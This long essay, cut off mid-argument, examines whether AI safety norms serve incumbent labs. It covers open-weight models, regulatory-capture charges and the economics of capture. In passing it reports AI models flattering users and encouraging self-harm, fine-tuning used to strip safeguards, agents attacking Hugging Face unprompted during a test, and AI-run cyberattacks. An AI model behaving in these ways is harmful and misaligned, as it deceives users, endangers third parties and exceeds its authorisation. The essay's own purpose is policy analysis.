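# Do AI safety norms serve incumbent firms? The charge of regulatory capture and the authority of calls for restraint

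## What is the charge, and why does restraint by norms depend on trust?

In September 2026 Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, asked his own industry to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed that outside evaluators work inside every leading AI company, that companies in democratic countries agree on limits to the speed of progress, and that governments try to coordinate with authoritarian states. David Sacks, who chairs the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, answered that Anthropic and its rival OpenAI could slow down whenever they chose. If they held out for regulation instead, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture" (post reproduced in The Tribune, *Frontier AI slowdown debate intensifies as David Sacks urges voluntary action*).

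Regulatory capture is the shaping of public rules by a regulated industry for its own benefit. The large labs, meaning the few companies that train the most capable models (chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind), want developers everywhere to test models for dangerous abilities and to withhold some of them. Critics, many of them advocates of freely downloadable models, reply that such restraint protects the labs' market position. Amodei's essay mentions this accusation. Much of the restraint rests not on law but on safety norms, which are shared expectations about what a responsible developer does and doesn't do. People follow a norm partly because they trust those who ask for it, so an accusation about motive might weaken these norms even if it is false.

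### Why nobody can recall an open-weight model

Training a modern AI model means adjusting a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, until the model gives useful answers, and anyone who has a copy of the weights has the model. The maker of a closed model keeps the weights on its own computers, and users reach the model only through the maker's service. The maker of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone can download, run and modify the model. People often loosely call these models "open source", but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, points out that most of their makers withhold the training data and code.

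A developer can withdraw a faulty closed model, but it can't recall copies of an open-weight one. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers then found that it flattered users to excess and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares that episode with the case of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from the same company with more than 3 million downloads a month. If OpenAI stopped offering it, every existing copy would still work. A hosting site can take a model down, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers a real barrier to casual misuse, but a determined person could still get the model from someone who kept a copy.

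Users who run a model themselves can also remove its safeguards. Some safeguards are separate programs that screen requests and answers, which these users can leave out. Others come from training the model to refuse harmful requests, which further training on a small set of new examples (fine-tuning) can undo. Casper and colleagues report that thousands of published text models were fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. Filtering dangerous material out of the data before training works considerably better, about ten times better than later defences in one result that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites. Even so, Casper and colleagues expect enough fine-tuning on enough data to defeat any safeguard, so defenders can only hope to increase the resources required.

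Open-weight developers accept much of this themselves. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but can never take them back. They wrote the framework for the governance group Concordia AI together with Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open-weight models and has no obvious reason to exaggerate their drawbacks.

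The safety gained from restraint over dangerous models therefore depends mostly on the least restrained developer and little on the average one. Suppose ten developers each hold a model that would give a novice real help with a serious cyberattack, and nine keep theirs private. If the tenth publishes, the nine have given up the benefits of publishing, and the public faces roughly the same danger as if all ten had published.

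Two considerations make this picture less severe. Running and retraining the largest models takes substantial computing power and skill, so Tse and colleagues think misuse at the frontier will come mainly from well-resourced actors. A release may also add little risk if equivalent tools are already available. Specialists call this added risk the marginal risk. It is an awkward standard for judging releases, because the first dangerous release does most of the harm and every later developer can truthfully say that theirs adds almost nothing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that a series of releases that are each tolerable can still add up to a large increase in risk.

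On benchmark data from 2025, that report put the best closed models less than a year ahead of the best open-weight ones. If the lead stays that short, a large lab that withholds a dangerous capability delays its spread by about a year, after which the outcome depends on people outside the lab. Sacks's advice to go ahead and slow down does not address this problem. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies argued the opposite in a joint statement, saying that no single company or country can slow things down alone.

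None of this settles whether developers should publish weights. Open models let researchers inspect what they study, let hospitals keep patient data on their own machines, and give small firms something to build on without paying a large lab. Amodei worries that the maker of an open model can't revoke access to it. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* notes that this is what attracts supporters, because no single company decides who may use the model. Asking developers to hold back weights therefore means asking for something valuable to be given up, and the large labs usually sell the alternative.

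### Laws, commitments and norms

Three kinds of rule could restrain a developer, and they differ in who enforces them. A law carries a legal penalty. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* notes that California and New York have passed laws requiring developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework and summaries of their test results, and it proposes to go further. A voluntary commitment is a promise a named company makes about its own conduct. Before the Paris AI summit of February 2025, more than 16 companies had promised to follow safety plans of their own. Anthropic asked governments to enforce the transparency of those plans, presumably because a company can change its own promise. A norm has no signatories and exists when developers expect certain conduct of one another and think less of those who fall short.

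One practice can take all three forms. Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, outside staff with access much like an employee's, and called on governments to require the same of its competitors. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying that laws take time, so companies should set standards together in the meantime. By November he had included embedded evaluators in an outline for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). The practice would be a norm if rival labs adopted it because their staff and customers expected it, without a law requiring it.

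In the November essay, Amodei also explains how he thinks such expectations spread. When a recruit accepts a job at Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then almost always take more interest in the practice. Customers and the press can exert similar pressure. Amodei is an interested party and offers no figures, but the mechanism is plausible for firms that compete for the same few thousand engineers. It has little effect on someone who publishes a modified model under a pseudonym and has no jobs to fill or customers to lose.

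Independent developers are the individuals, communities, university groups and small firms that train, modify or publish models outside the large labs. Hugging Face (2026), which runs the main site for sharing open-weight models, counted 13 million users and more than 2 million public models in 2025. It attributed 39% of downloads to independent or unaffiliated developers, up from 17% before 2022. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025), the research behind these download shares, covers 851,000 models. Among models created in the year to August 2025, those from unaffiliated users drew 33.8% of downloads, compared with 17.1% for developers identified as being in China and 15.8% for those in the United States.

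Download counts measure how widely a model is distributed, which is a poor guide to how dangerous it is. Most of these developers compress, adapt and redistribute models that a company trained rather than training powerful models from scratch, so their restraint concerns choices such as whether to remove a model's safeguards or pass on a copy without them. Downloads are also concentrated. Longpre and colleagues took the 200 most popular models of each week over five years, 2,875 in all, and found that they account for 49.6% of downloads. A norm that the publishers of those models kept would cover a large part of ordinary use. It would not cover the many less popular models, and one copy of a dangerous model is enough to cause harm.

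The law does a poor job of regulating this group. The California and New York requirements apply to developers of frontier models, not to a student who retrains a small downloaded model. Many people, often in several countries, may have altered a model before it does any harm, and Casper and colleagues note that this makes it hard to say who is accountable. The developer who published the original weights usually cannot see how anyone uses them. Hosting sites can help by enforcing their terms of service. Otherwise, small or anonymous developers hold back mostly because of their own view of what is decent and the opinion of their peers.

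A norm can influence people who mean no harm, who far outnumber the determined criminals it will not stop. These people have to decide whether a request for caution deserves their attention, when following it means giving something up and ignoring it carries no penalty. Holding back under these conditions is called norm-based restraint, and it depends on trust.

### A sound rule and a speaker nobody believes

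Legitimacy is the belief, among people subject to a rule, that they ought to follow it. Moral authority is a person's or company's standing to ask others for restraint. People often conflate the two, and both are separate from whether the rule is good.

Suppose the owner of the only garage in a small town tells every driver to have their brakes checked once a year. The advice is good, and it brings him business. Then the town learns that he has not checked the brakes on his own tow truck for years. He loses his moral authority, but the town's brakes still wear out as fast as before. Drivers who understand cars will keep having theirs checked, perhaps by someone else, but those who relied only on his word no longer have a reason to, and some will skip the check. If the town council had adopted the yearly check after looking at accident records and hearing from drivers, the rule might keep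 its legitimacy, because nobody's belief in it would depend on the garage owner.

So in principle a rule's merit does not depend on who proposes it, but in practice the speaker's standing matters to anyone who cannot judge the rule independently. Many independent developers cannot judge the most serious warnings for themselves, because the evidence comes from unreleased models inside the large labs. Townhall (2026), a conservative outlet that sides with Sacks, printed more of his reply, including the sentence "I don't see what you see in the lab," which is true of nearly everyone. This applies less to warnings about open-weight models already in circulation, since any competent researcher can download one and test whether its safeguards can be removed.

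In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) mostly separates Amodei from his proposals. He believes Amodei is sincere and calls his three steps "potentially good ideas". But he objects to Amodei setting the terms, because Anthropic is leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, the proposals would all benefit it, and Karpf expects it to revise them when they get in its way. He also argues that evaluators inside a company achieve little unless a government can compel the company to listen, a criticism that would apply whoever had made the proposal. A reader can judge the design separately from whether they trust Amodei, but arguments about AI safety norms often shift between the two.

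### Two senses of regulatory capture

The word "capture" covers two accusations. The first is that a government sets up an agency to control an industry, and over the years the industry comes to control the agency. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) defines capture in roughly this way, as industries coming to dominate the agencies or legislatures that oversee them. The second accusation is that the industry wants the rule from the beginning and helps to write it. The same article quotes the economist George Stigler, who held that regulation generally "is acquired by the industry".

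Sacks means the second. Axios reported in the summer of 2026 that the United States still had no detailed federal safety standards for AI models, so there was hardly a federal regime for the labs to have influenced. The two accusations require different evidence. Evidence that an agency has become lenient would come from its decisions over time and from the movement of staff between it and the industry. Evidence that firms sought a rule for their own advantage would come from what they lobbied for, whom the rule would burden, and whether they also supported rules that went against their own interests.

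Neither accusation requires bribery or even bad faith. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) lists more ordinary routes: the industry knows more than its regulator, staff move between the two, and firms influence which problems reach the agenda. An official who hears only from large labs may come to see AI as they do without anyone intending it. However, *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which is sceptical of central AI regulation, observes that technology firms have seldom lobbied for new barriers against competitors in recent decades, and have more often turned existing rules to their advantage. If that is right, general suspicion of industry-backed regulation is weaker evidence here than it might be elsewhere, and the accusations have to rest more on the particular record.

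Critics who say that safety norms have been captured mean that the large labs have had too much say over what counts as responsible, and that "responsible" has come to mean "closed". This is a looser sense of capture than the strict one, because a norm has no agency to dominate and no statute to draft. A developer who believes the charge has a reason to ignore a warning without examining it.

That leaves three questions. Is the charge true, judging by economics, the lobbying record and the labs' own conduct? Whether or not it is true, does it make independent developers less willing to hold back a dangerous model when no law compels them? If it does, what would the labs, or somebody better placed, have to do to repair the damage?

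## Who says that AI safety norms serve large firms, and what exactly do they allege?

People who accuse the large labs of regulatory capture often mean different things. Some think the labs don't believe their own warnings and issue them to sell products or win rules they like. Some accept that the warnings are sincere but object that the remedies favour the companies proposing them. Others hold that the labs, their investors, safety campaigners and outside evaluators belong to one network and only appear to be independent. Others complain that talk of human extinction draws attention away from harm that AI is already doing.

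Any of these could be true while the rest are false. A company whose founders are sincerely afraid of AI might still ask for a licence that its rivals can't afford, and a cynical company might happen to propose a good rule. The accusers have interests too. Sacks is a venture capitalist, the investor Marc Andreessen backs AI start-ups, and Yann LeCun made his best-known accusations while he worked for Meta, which was publishing open-weight models. Having an interest doesn't make the accusers wrong, and the same is true of Anthropic.

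### Are the fears feigned?

This accusation is older than ChatGPT. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue a piece of writing for several paragraphs, and declined to publish the full version because people might use it to produce deceptive text in bulk. It released a small version at once and larger ones over the following months. Anima Anandkumar, who directed machine-learning research at Nvidia, accused OpenAI on Twitter of hyping its work, spreading fear and making the work harder for other scientists to reproduce. OpenAI replied that it was experimenting with responsible release, and it had acknowledged from the start that some other researchers could rebuild the model. In November it published the full model and reported no strong evidence of misuse.

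That harmless outcome is weak evidence that the fear was insincere, since a sincere precaution against an uncertain danger would often end the same way. OpenAI also wasn't selling GPT-2, although it created a profit-seeking arm the following month. Jack Clark, then its policy director, and Amodei, then its research director, later co-founded Anthropic, where they faced the same accusation.

By 2023 the labs had products. In October of that year Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's deep-learning team, told the *Australian Financial Review* that some large technology companies would rather not compete with open-source models and were stirring up fear of extinction, which gave lobbyists a weapon. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, replied on X that he had left Google so that he could speak freely about this danger. His case shows that someone who had given up the commercial reason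 to voice the fear still held it, though it doesn't show that any executive was sincere.

Sacks has often made a weaker claim, that the labs exaggerate. On a podcast in May 2025, he called loss of control and mass unemployment "legitimate things to worry about" but said there was "simply no evidence" for the level of alarm, and he suspected an agenda. Freedom Bunker's partisan *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) reproduces his words. In October 2025, Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, went further in a response on X to Clark's essay about building powerful systems that "we do not fully understand". *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) quotes him as saying that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering".

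Clark called the attack "perplexing". Albergotti (2025) drew on years of experience weighing corporate spin to conclude, in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it". He attributed the quarrel to a real disagreement about where the technology is heading. This is one editor's impression, though he has less at stake than either party. He also quoted Liron Shapira, a commentator who worries about AI himself. Shapira thinks Anthropic's staff are sincere but still calls the company hypocritical, because its work on AI makes it seem acceptable for anyone to build AI.

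In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers had used AI to run a cyberattack with almost no human oversight, and Senator Chris Murphy called for tougher regulation. According to The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*, LeCun accused companies like Anthropic of using questionable studies to frighten people into rules that would shut out open models. Anthropic had said that it published the case to help others defend themselves. Some security researchers complained that the report gave too little technical detail for them to verify its claims, which supports LeCun's doubts about the evidence. His account of Anthropic's motive fits the case less well, because the hackers had misused the company's own closed model. But the episode also let Anthropic show that it could detect abusers and cut them off, which the maker of an open-weight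 model can't do.

In 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public, some of the criticism concerned investors. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the data firm PitchBook, told the Associated Press that the calls for caution were meant to curry favour with investors, and that the biggest companies were building a wall around the sector "using the safety as the reason" (*Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety*, Los Angeles Times). But other critics complain that the warnings are bad for business, which would undercut their value as a sales pitch. Kahn's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (2026) reports that in August the investor Gavin Baker blamed Amodei for turning the public against AI and so making things harder for AI companies. Even Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), a column hostile to Anthropic, cites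 a CNBC report that the company's share filing would list a backlash against AI as a risk.

The better evidence of sincerity dates from before large sums were at stake. Altman wrote on his blog in early 2015, months before OpenAI was founded, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. Amodei dates his work on AI risk to 2016, long before Anthropic existed. Senior executives were also among the lab employees who signed the July 2026 joint statement on slowing down (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). It would be strange if all of them were pretending, though they could still be exaggerating a fear they really have.

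### Sincere fears and profitable remedies

In May 2023 Altman recommended to a US Senate subcommittee that a new agency license AI work above a certain scale of capabilities. He added that new rules shouldn't hold back smaller companies, researchers or open-source models. Three weeks later Andreessen's essay "Why AI Will Save the World" applied the economist Bruce Yandle's phrase "bootleggers and Baptists" to AI regulation. In Yandle's story, Baptists supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers supported them because they sold alcohol illegally on Sundays. In Andreessen's version, the Baptists are the true believers in AI danger, and the bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if regulation left them as a government-approved cartel.

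The Baptists in this argument can be sincere, which makes it much harder to dismiss than the claim that the fears are fake. LeCun put the argument more bluntly in October 2023, when he accused Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, of lobbying to capture the regulation of AI. He predicted that a small number of companies would end up controlling the technology. Hassabis publicly disagreed. Altman could point to the exemption he had proposed, but a licence required only above a high threshold spares today's small firms and then hinders any that try to grow past that threshold.

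Andreessen has since claimed that the government, too, wanted AI concentrated in a few firms. PJ Media's *The AI 'Pause' Might Not Be What You Think it Is* (2026) reprints his account of meetings in which Biden administration officials told him that AI would be a business of two or three big companies and that he shouldn't fund start-ups. The account is his own paraphrase of private meetings, and he invests in start-ups, which such a policy would have hurt.

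In an October 2025 post, Sacks blamed Anthropic for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups. The dispute seems to have grown out of Anthropic's support for SB 53, California's law on transparency and whistleblowers. Clark replied, in The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*, that the company would have preferred a single federal standard and backed the state law only because Congress had failed to act. He said simple rules with thresholds to protect start-ups could help "the entire ecosystem", and compared them to food labels. Anthropic was the only major AI company to support the bill publicly, though OpenAI said after it passed that it could accept it. The lack of public support from other large firms is some evidence against the charge that the law served them.

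By August 2026 Sacks was calling Amodei's ideas a "DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences. Amodei replied that Anthropic tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow the frontier companies and help smaller competitors, usually by exempting firms below a certain revenue or training budget. Kahn sided mostly with Amodei. He conceded that food safety rules are probably easier for large restaurant chains to follow than for small restaurants, but said San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants and its diners are better off with the rules. He also reported what may be the real disagreement, in which both men could be sincere. Sacks thinks frontier AI is too powerful to centralise, and says Amodei thinks it is too powerful to distribute.

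Amodei's essay of 12 September 2026 gave the critics better material by asking for government support because some forms of coordination between competitors are "legally challenging". The next day, in a reply that Townhall printed, Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI to stop pretending that they needed antitrust law suspended "so you can form a cartel". The legal obstacle is probably real. Felstead (2026) had already warned in June, in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, that antitrust law might prevent a coordinated pause. Antitrust law would not stop a company from slowing down alone.

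*Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, published in The American Conservative, makes the charge by analogy with American railway companies, which once lobbied for the compulsory publication of their rates so that cartel members could catch anyone secretly undercutting the agreed price. The article argues that embedded evaluators would likewise help AI labs enforce an agreement to slow development. The analogy has some force, because the labs compete largely on how capable their models are, and a verified agreement to slow improvement would restrain that competition. The agreement would still be worthwhile for the public if the danger is as great as Amodei thinks, but the analogy is not evidence about the size of the danger.

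Sacks also wrote in his post that slowing down was simply good business, because a really damaging cyberattack would expose the labs to huge product-liability claims and customers already avoid unpredictable models. This is a reason to doubt that the labs are being altruistic, but it holds only if their models are dangerous, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that their fear is feigned.

The timing counts against Amodei. He writes that a pause made little sense in 2023, when Anthropic was well behind OpenAI, and he called for slowing down after his company had taken the lead and, as Karpf adds, was telling investors about a $30 trillion market. Amodei says that the earlier models were too weak to teach researchers much about keeping AI under control, and that since the summer AI has been speeding up its own development. He also cites an incident in July, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents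 attacked Hugging Face during a test without being asked to. Outsiders can't check much of the claim about speed, but they can check the July incident, which involved a rival's agents.

Amodei's outline for legislation, published on 30 November, went beyond embedded evaluators. It would require companies to assess risks before training a powerful model or using it internally, and to accept outside testing. A new model could be used to improve its successors only after a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days, and an agency could block models whose safeguards were inadequate for their abilities. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, described the reception outside Anthropic as chilly. Hot Air (2026), a conservative site, called the plan a fence around the American frontier companies. It also carried an allegation that Anthropic's lobbyists had circulated a definition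 of "frontier" low enough to catch models trained with a hundredth of the computing power of today's largest. This allegation can be checked against the lobbying record.

The November text answers two earlier complaints. Sacks had accused the labs of wanting an approval process that "supersedes product liability", and the Townhall column had objected that the September essay didn't mention liability. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), companies would remain liable for harm under ordinary law even if they followed all the new rules. The other complaint came from Conrad Stosz, a former head of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's testing body. He observed in September that the labs weren't asking for more oversight from the center. In November, Amodei named it as an agency that could block models.

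Some critics think Amodei's plan is too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) quotes Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, who wants to ban AI "too powerful for humans to control". Casar's bill would cost Anthropic far more than Amodei's plan would.

### A single network

Andreessen's 2023 essay made an early version of the network charge by counting people who draw salaries or grants for warning about AI among the bootleggers. The fuller version came after Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and wrote that the industry was "gambling with our lives". According to the Townhall column, the first three accounts to spread his post belong to people who run groups funded through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. That fund directs the giving of Jaan Tallinn, an investor in Anthropic. The column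 adds that Coxon once held a scholarship from the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz, another investor, and concludes that the people who own Anthropic also fund the movement demanding its regulation.

The American Conservative also links Anthropic to METR, a non-profit that tests AI models and that Amodei had suggested as an embedded evaluator. It says METR gets part of its money from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president, Amodei's sister Daniela. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, though that alone does not settle whether it is independent. Hot Air goes furthest, asserting that Anthropic, its investors and its founders directly control the institutions that would do the auditing, but the friendships, marriages and grants it offers as evidence do not amount to control.

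The column wrongly says that Moskovitz led Anthropic's first large funding round. The company's 2021 announcement named Tallinn as the leader and Moskovitz as one participant. The column also reports that 76% of a sample of 3,500 accounts reposting Coxon were foreign, which has no bearing on whether Anthropic organised anything.

The ties are mostly real, but they could have an innocent explanation. A small circle of people began to worry about advanced AI well before it was profitable, and some of them had money. They funded research, campaigns and, in Anthropic's case, a company. That would produce the same grants, friendships and marriages without anybody giving orders.

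The two explanations predict different behaviour when the members' interests diverge. Coxon wanted a pause, which Amodei calls "both infeasible and undesirable". Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and now leads a safety organisation, said he had advised Coxon before the resignation. He told the Associated Press that the labs' talk was a way to "dissipate and redirect this political will". If he is part of Anthropic's network, his criticism does not help the company. The agency reported in the Los Angeles Times that the companies saw Coxon's post as a chance to advertise their caution, which suggests opportunism more than orchestration.

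### Extinction talk and present harms

In June 2023, a few weeks after the heads of the large labs signed a one-sentence statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, *Nature* published an editorial against "fearmongering narratives about existential risks". *Big bang, low bar*, a paper that disputes the editorial, quotes its headline request to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". That August, the researchers Alex Hanna and Emily Bender made a similar case in *Scientific American*. The present harms that concern these critics include biased decisions, deepfake pornography and misinformation. In one version of the argument, talk of extinction is a distraction that also suits technology companies, because they can discuss a future catastrophe without changing the products they sell now.

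Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, repeated the complaint in September 2026. She told the Associated Press that the focus on extinction was again drawing attention away from risks that exist today, such as military systems that already kill people. An OpenAI spokesperson answered that the company had recently paused training of its most advanced models. That reply addresses the charge of insincerity but hardly addresses Shoker's complaint.

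The distraction claim is the only one of the four that researchers have tested experimentally. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online survey experiments, run in 2024 with 10,800 people in total, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in the United Kingdom. Some participants read five headlines with opening text about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Other groups read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups would differ in content but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how large its impact would be.

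The extinction headlines raised participants' ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not reliably lower concern about immediate harms, which participants rated as more likely than extinction whatever they had read. In the second experiment, the extinction headlines cut the rated impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, which narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests. There was no such drop in the third and largest experiment.

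So ordinary readers probably aren't distracted, at least by a few headlines. But the allegation was mostly about which problems ministers, funders and regulators spend their limited time on. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this distinction and contrasts the experiments with work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas make documented harms less visible. A survey of the public can't show which is right.

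In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) report testing messages on 1,063 people. They argue that public concern rises when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health, and that campaigns about extinction have failed to produce lasting engagement. They work for organisations that want to mobilise the public, so they have a professional interest in the answer. If they are right, warnings of extinction are a poor way to capture public attention, which counts against the suspicion that firms planned them for that purpose. The warnings may still work on officials.

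### What evidence would settle each allegation

Private records would be the best test of whether executives are feigning fear. Emails in which they dismissed the dangers they described in public would confirm the charge, much as the tobacco companies' internal papers revealed what those companies knew about smoking. Records of the same alarm in private would be strong evidence against it, as would a warning repeated when it cost the speaker a sale. Whether the fears are correct is a separate question, and answering it requires outsiders to reproduce the dangerous behaviour.

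Outsiders can judge the remedies without knowing anyone's motives. The text of each proposal shows where the thresholds are, and outsiders can work out whether a firm just below one could afford to cross it. Persistent lobbying for low thresholds, or against liability that falls mainly on the labs, would support the allegation, and the opposite pattern would count against it. A company's own account of its concessions is weaker evidence, because critics can reinterpret almost anything. When Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, for example, a post that Hot Air reproduced called the delay a missed deadline presented as restraint.

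Lists of shared donors can't show whether the network is controlled, since we would expect them under either explanation. A funder who withdrew money after an unwelcome finding, or an evaluator who let a lab soften a report, would show control. If evaluators published damaging results about the labs closest to them and kept their funding, that would be strong evidence against control.

Testing the distraction allegation would require measuring institutional attention, by comparing hearings, budgets, research grants and enforcement actions before and after the warnings of 2023 and 2026. The comparison would show whether work on discrimination, surveillance or fraud shrank as work on extinction risk grew. If both grew together, the allegation would fail for institutions, where it is most plausible.

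## How could a safety rule profit the firms that ask for it?

Long before anyone sold an AI model, economists had several explanations for why a firm would ask for a safety rule even though obeying it costs money. Critics of the large labs borrow from all of them but usually leave out the conditions they depend on.

### Why an industry might want regulation

Stigler (1971), in *The Theory of Economic Regulation*, treated regulation as something that industries demand and politicians supply. A government can tax, forbid and subsidise, which no company can do for itself. Stigler expected industries to ask it for money, barriers against new competitors, limits on substitute products and help in keeping prices up. For example, butter producers wanted to suppress margarine. An open-weight model is a substitute for a closed one in much the same way, so the limits on substitutes are the part of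 Stigler's theory closest to the charge against the labs.

On this theory, industries tend to get what they want because they are better organised than the people who pay. ProMarket (2021) explains that firms in a small group can more easily act together, so they lobby, finance campaigns and hire former politicians, while consumers are too scattered and ill-informed to resist. Independent developers, such as students who adapt models in the evenings, resemble consumers in that they don't employ lobbyists. But Meta, Nvidia and investors such as Andreessen also advocate for open models, and they can afford lobbyists.

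Stigler also expected regulation to treat small firms generously, a point the labs' critics rarely mention. He argued that small firms have more influence in politics than in an ordinary market, where influence depends on sales. His example was the American oil import quotas, which gave small refiners more than their proportionate share. His theory therefore predicts exemptions for small firms, so an exemption in an AI proposal doesn't show that the proposal is free of the influence he described.

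Stigler's article made the idea of regulatory capture famous, though Carrigan and Coglianese note that it never uses the phrase. The theory has well-known weaknesses, and an essay in ProMarket lists overclaiming first among them. Stigler's claim that industries acquire regulation "as a rule" was too strong, since the US Congress opened airlines to competition in 1978 and trucking in 1980 even though many established firms objected.

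### How a firm can gain from a rule that also costs it money

Steven Salop and David Scheffman's *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) compares two ways of harming a competitor. A firm that sells below cost to drive out a rival loses money now in the hope of charging higher prices later, and a large firm loses money faster than a small one. A firm that raises its rival's costs doesn't have to take that risk. The rival raises its prices or sells less straight away, so the first firm can benefit even if the rival stays in business. One of the paper's examples is a compulsory product standard, which might exclude rivals at almost no cost to the dominant firm.

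Their condition is that the firm gains if the price it can charge for its current output rises by more than its own average cost. Suppose a large company sells a subscription for $20 that costs it $12 to provide. A new rule adds 50 cents to its cost per subscription and $3 to that of its smaller rivals. The rivals raise their prices, so the large company can charge $21.50 without losing customers. Its profit on each subscription rises from $8 to $9, even though the rule raised every firm's costs.

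Amodei promised to accept embedded evaluators at Anthropic and wants governments to require them of competitors. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) calls this plan a classic case of raising rivals' costs, because a constraint that a firm has put on itself becomes an advantage only when the state extends it to others. This description is incomplete, because if evaluators cost OpenAI and Anthropic about the same, neither gains on the other. They could gain only at the expense of smaller firms, and only if the rule covered those firms too.

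The profit also depends on customers having no alternative. If an American rule raised the labs' costs while a Chinese open-weight model remained free to download, the labs could not raise their prices by much and would have to absorb the increase themselves. The theory predicts that labs with such competitors would also want restrictions on the foreign models.

### Sincere allies

Yandle's idea of "bootleggers and Baptists" explains why profitable rules often have principled supporters. He wrote the original essay while he was executive director of the Federal Trade Commission, as he recalls in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*. He asked what industry and labour want from regulators, and concluded that they want "protection from competition, from technological change, and from losses that threaten profits and ..." (quoted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day*, 2025). He found an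 early example in Magna Carta, where a provision on how people in England had to weave cloth protected the weavers of London.

In his theory, the moralists give politicians a respectable reason to act, and the profiteers benefit without having to explain themselves. The two groups need not agree on much. A ban on Sunday alcohol sales pleased both, but a serious campaign against illegal alcohol would have pleased only the Baptists. Their interests diverge over the details of a rule, so an outsider should look there for signs of profiteering.

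American air pollution law shows how much the details of a rule can matter. In *Clean Coal/Dirty Air* (1981), Bruce Ackerman and William Hassler examined rules that in effect made new coal-fired power stations install scrubbers, which remove sulphur from smoke, even if they burned low-sulphur coal. Environmental groups wanted less sulphur in the air, while eastern mining companies, whose coal was high in sulphur, wanted to stop power stations from switching to cleaner western coal. An emissions limit that let each station choose its method could have cut pollution for less money, but it would not have protected the eastern mines.

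Il Foglio observes that in Amodei's case the preacher and the bootlegger are the same person. That makes the theory harder to apply, because looking at who supports a rule can't separate the two interests. The most useful evidence left is which rule designs he favors over others.

### What a small-firm exemption fixes

Suppose a law required every AI developer to pay for an outside audit costing $2 million a year, whatever the firm's size. The audit would take 0.02% of revenue at a firm with $10 billion in revenue, but 40% at a firm with $5 million, which would probably give up building models. The large firm could truthfully call the audit a modest precaution, even though the law would remove a competitor.

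If a coverage threshold exempts firms with revenue below $500 million, the small firm pays nothing. A firm just above the threshold pays 0.4% of its revenue, which is twenty times the share that the largest firm pays but still not much. If it keeps 20 cents of every extra dollar in sales as profit, another $10 million of sales covers the audit, so it has little reason to stay small. The threshold therefore solves most of the problem.

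If compliance were expensive, some firms would stop growing just short of the threshold. At $50 million a year, compliance would cost 10% of revenue at the threshold, and the same firm would need $250 million in extra sales before it was better off for having crossed. Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen found this behaviour in French data in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (2016). An unusual number of firms had slightly fewer than 50 employees, the size at which many labour regulations begin to apply.

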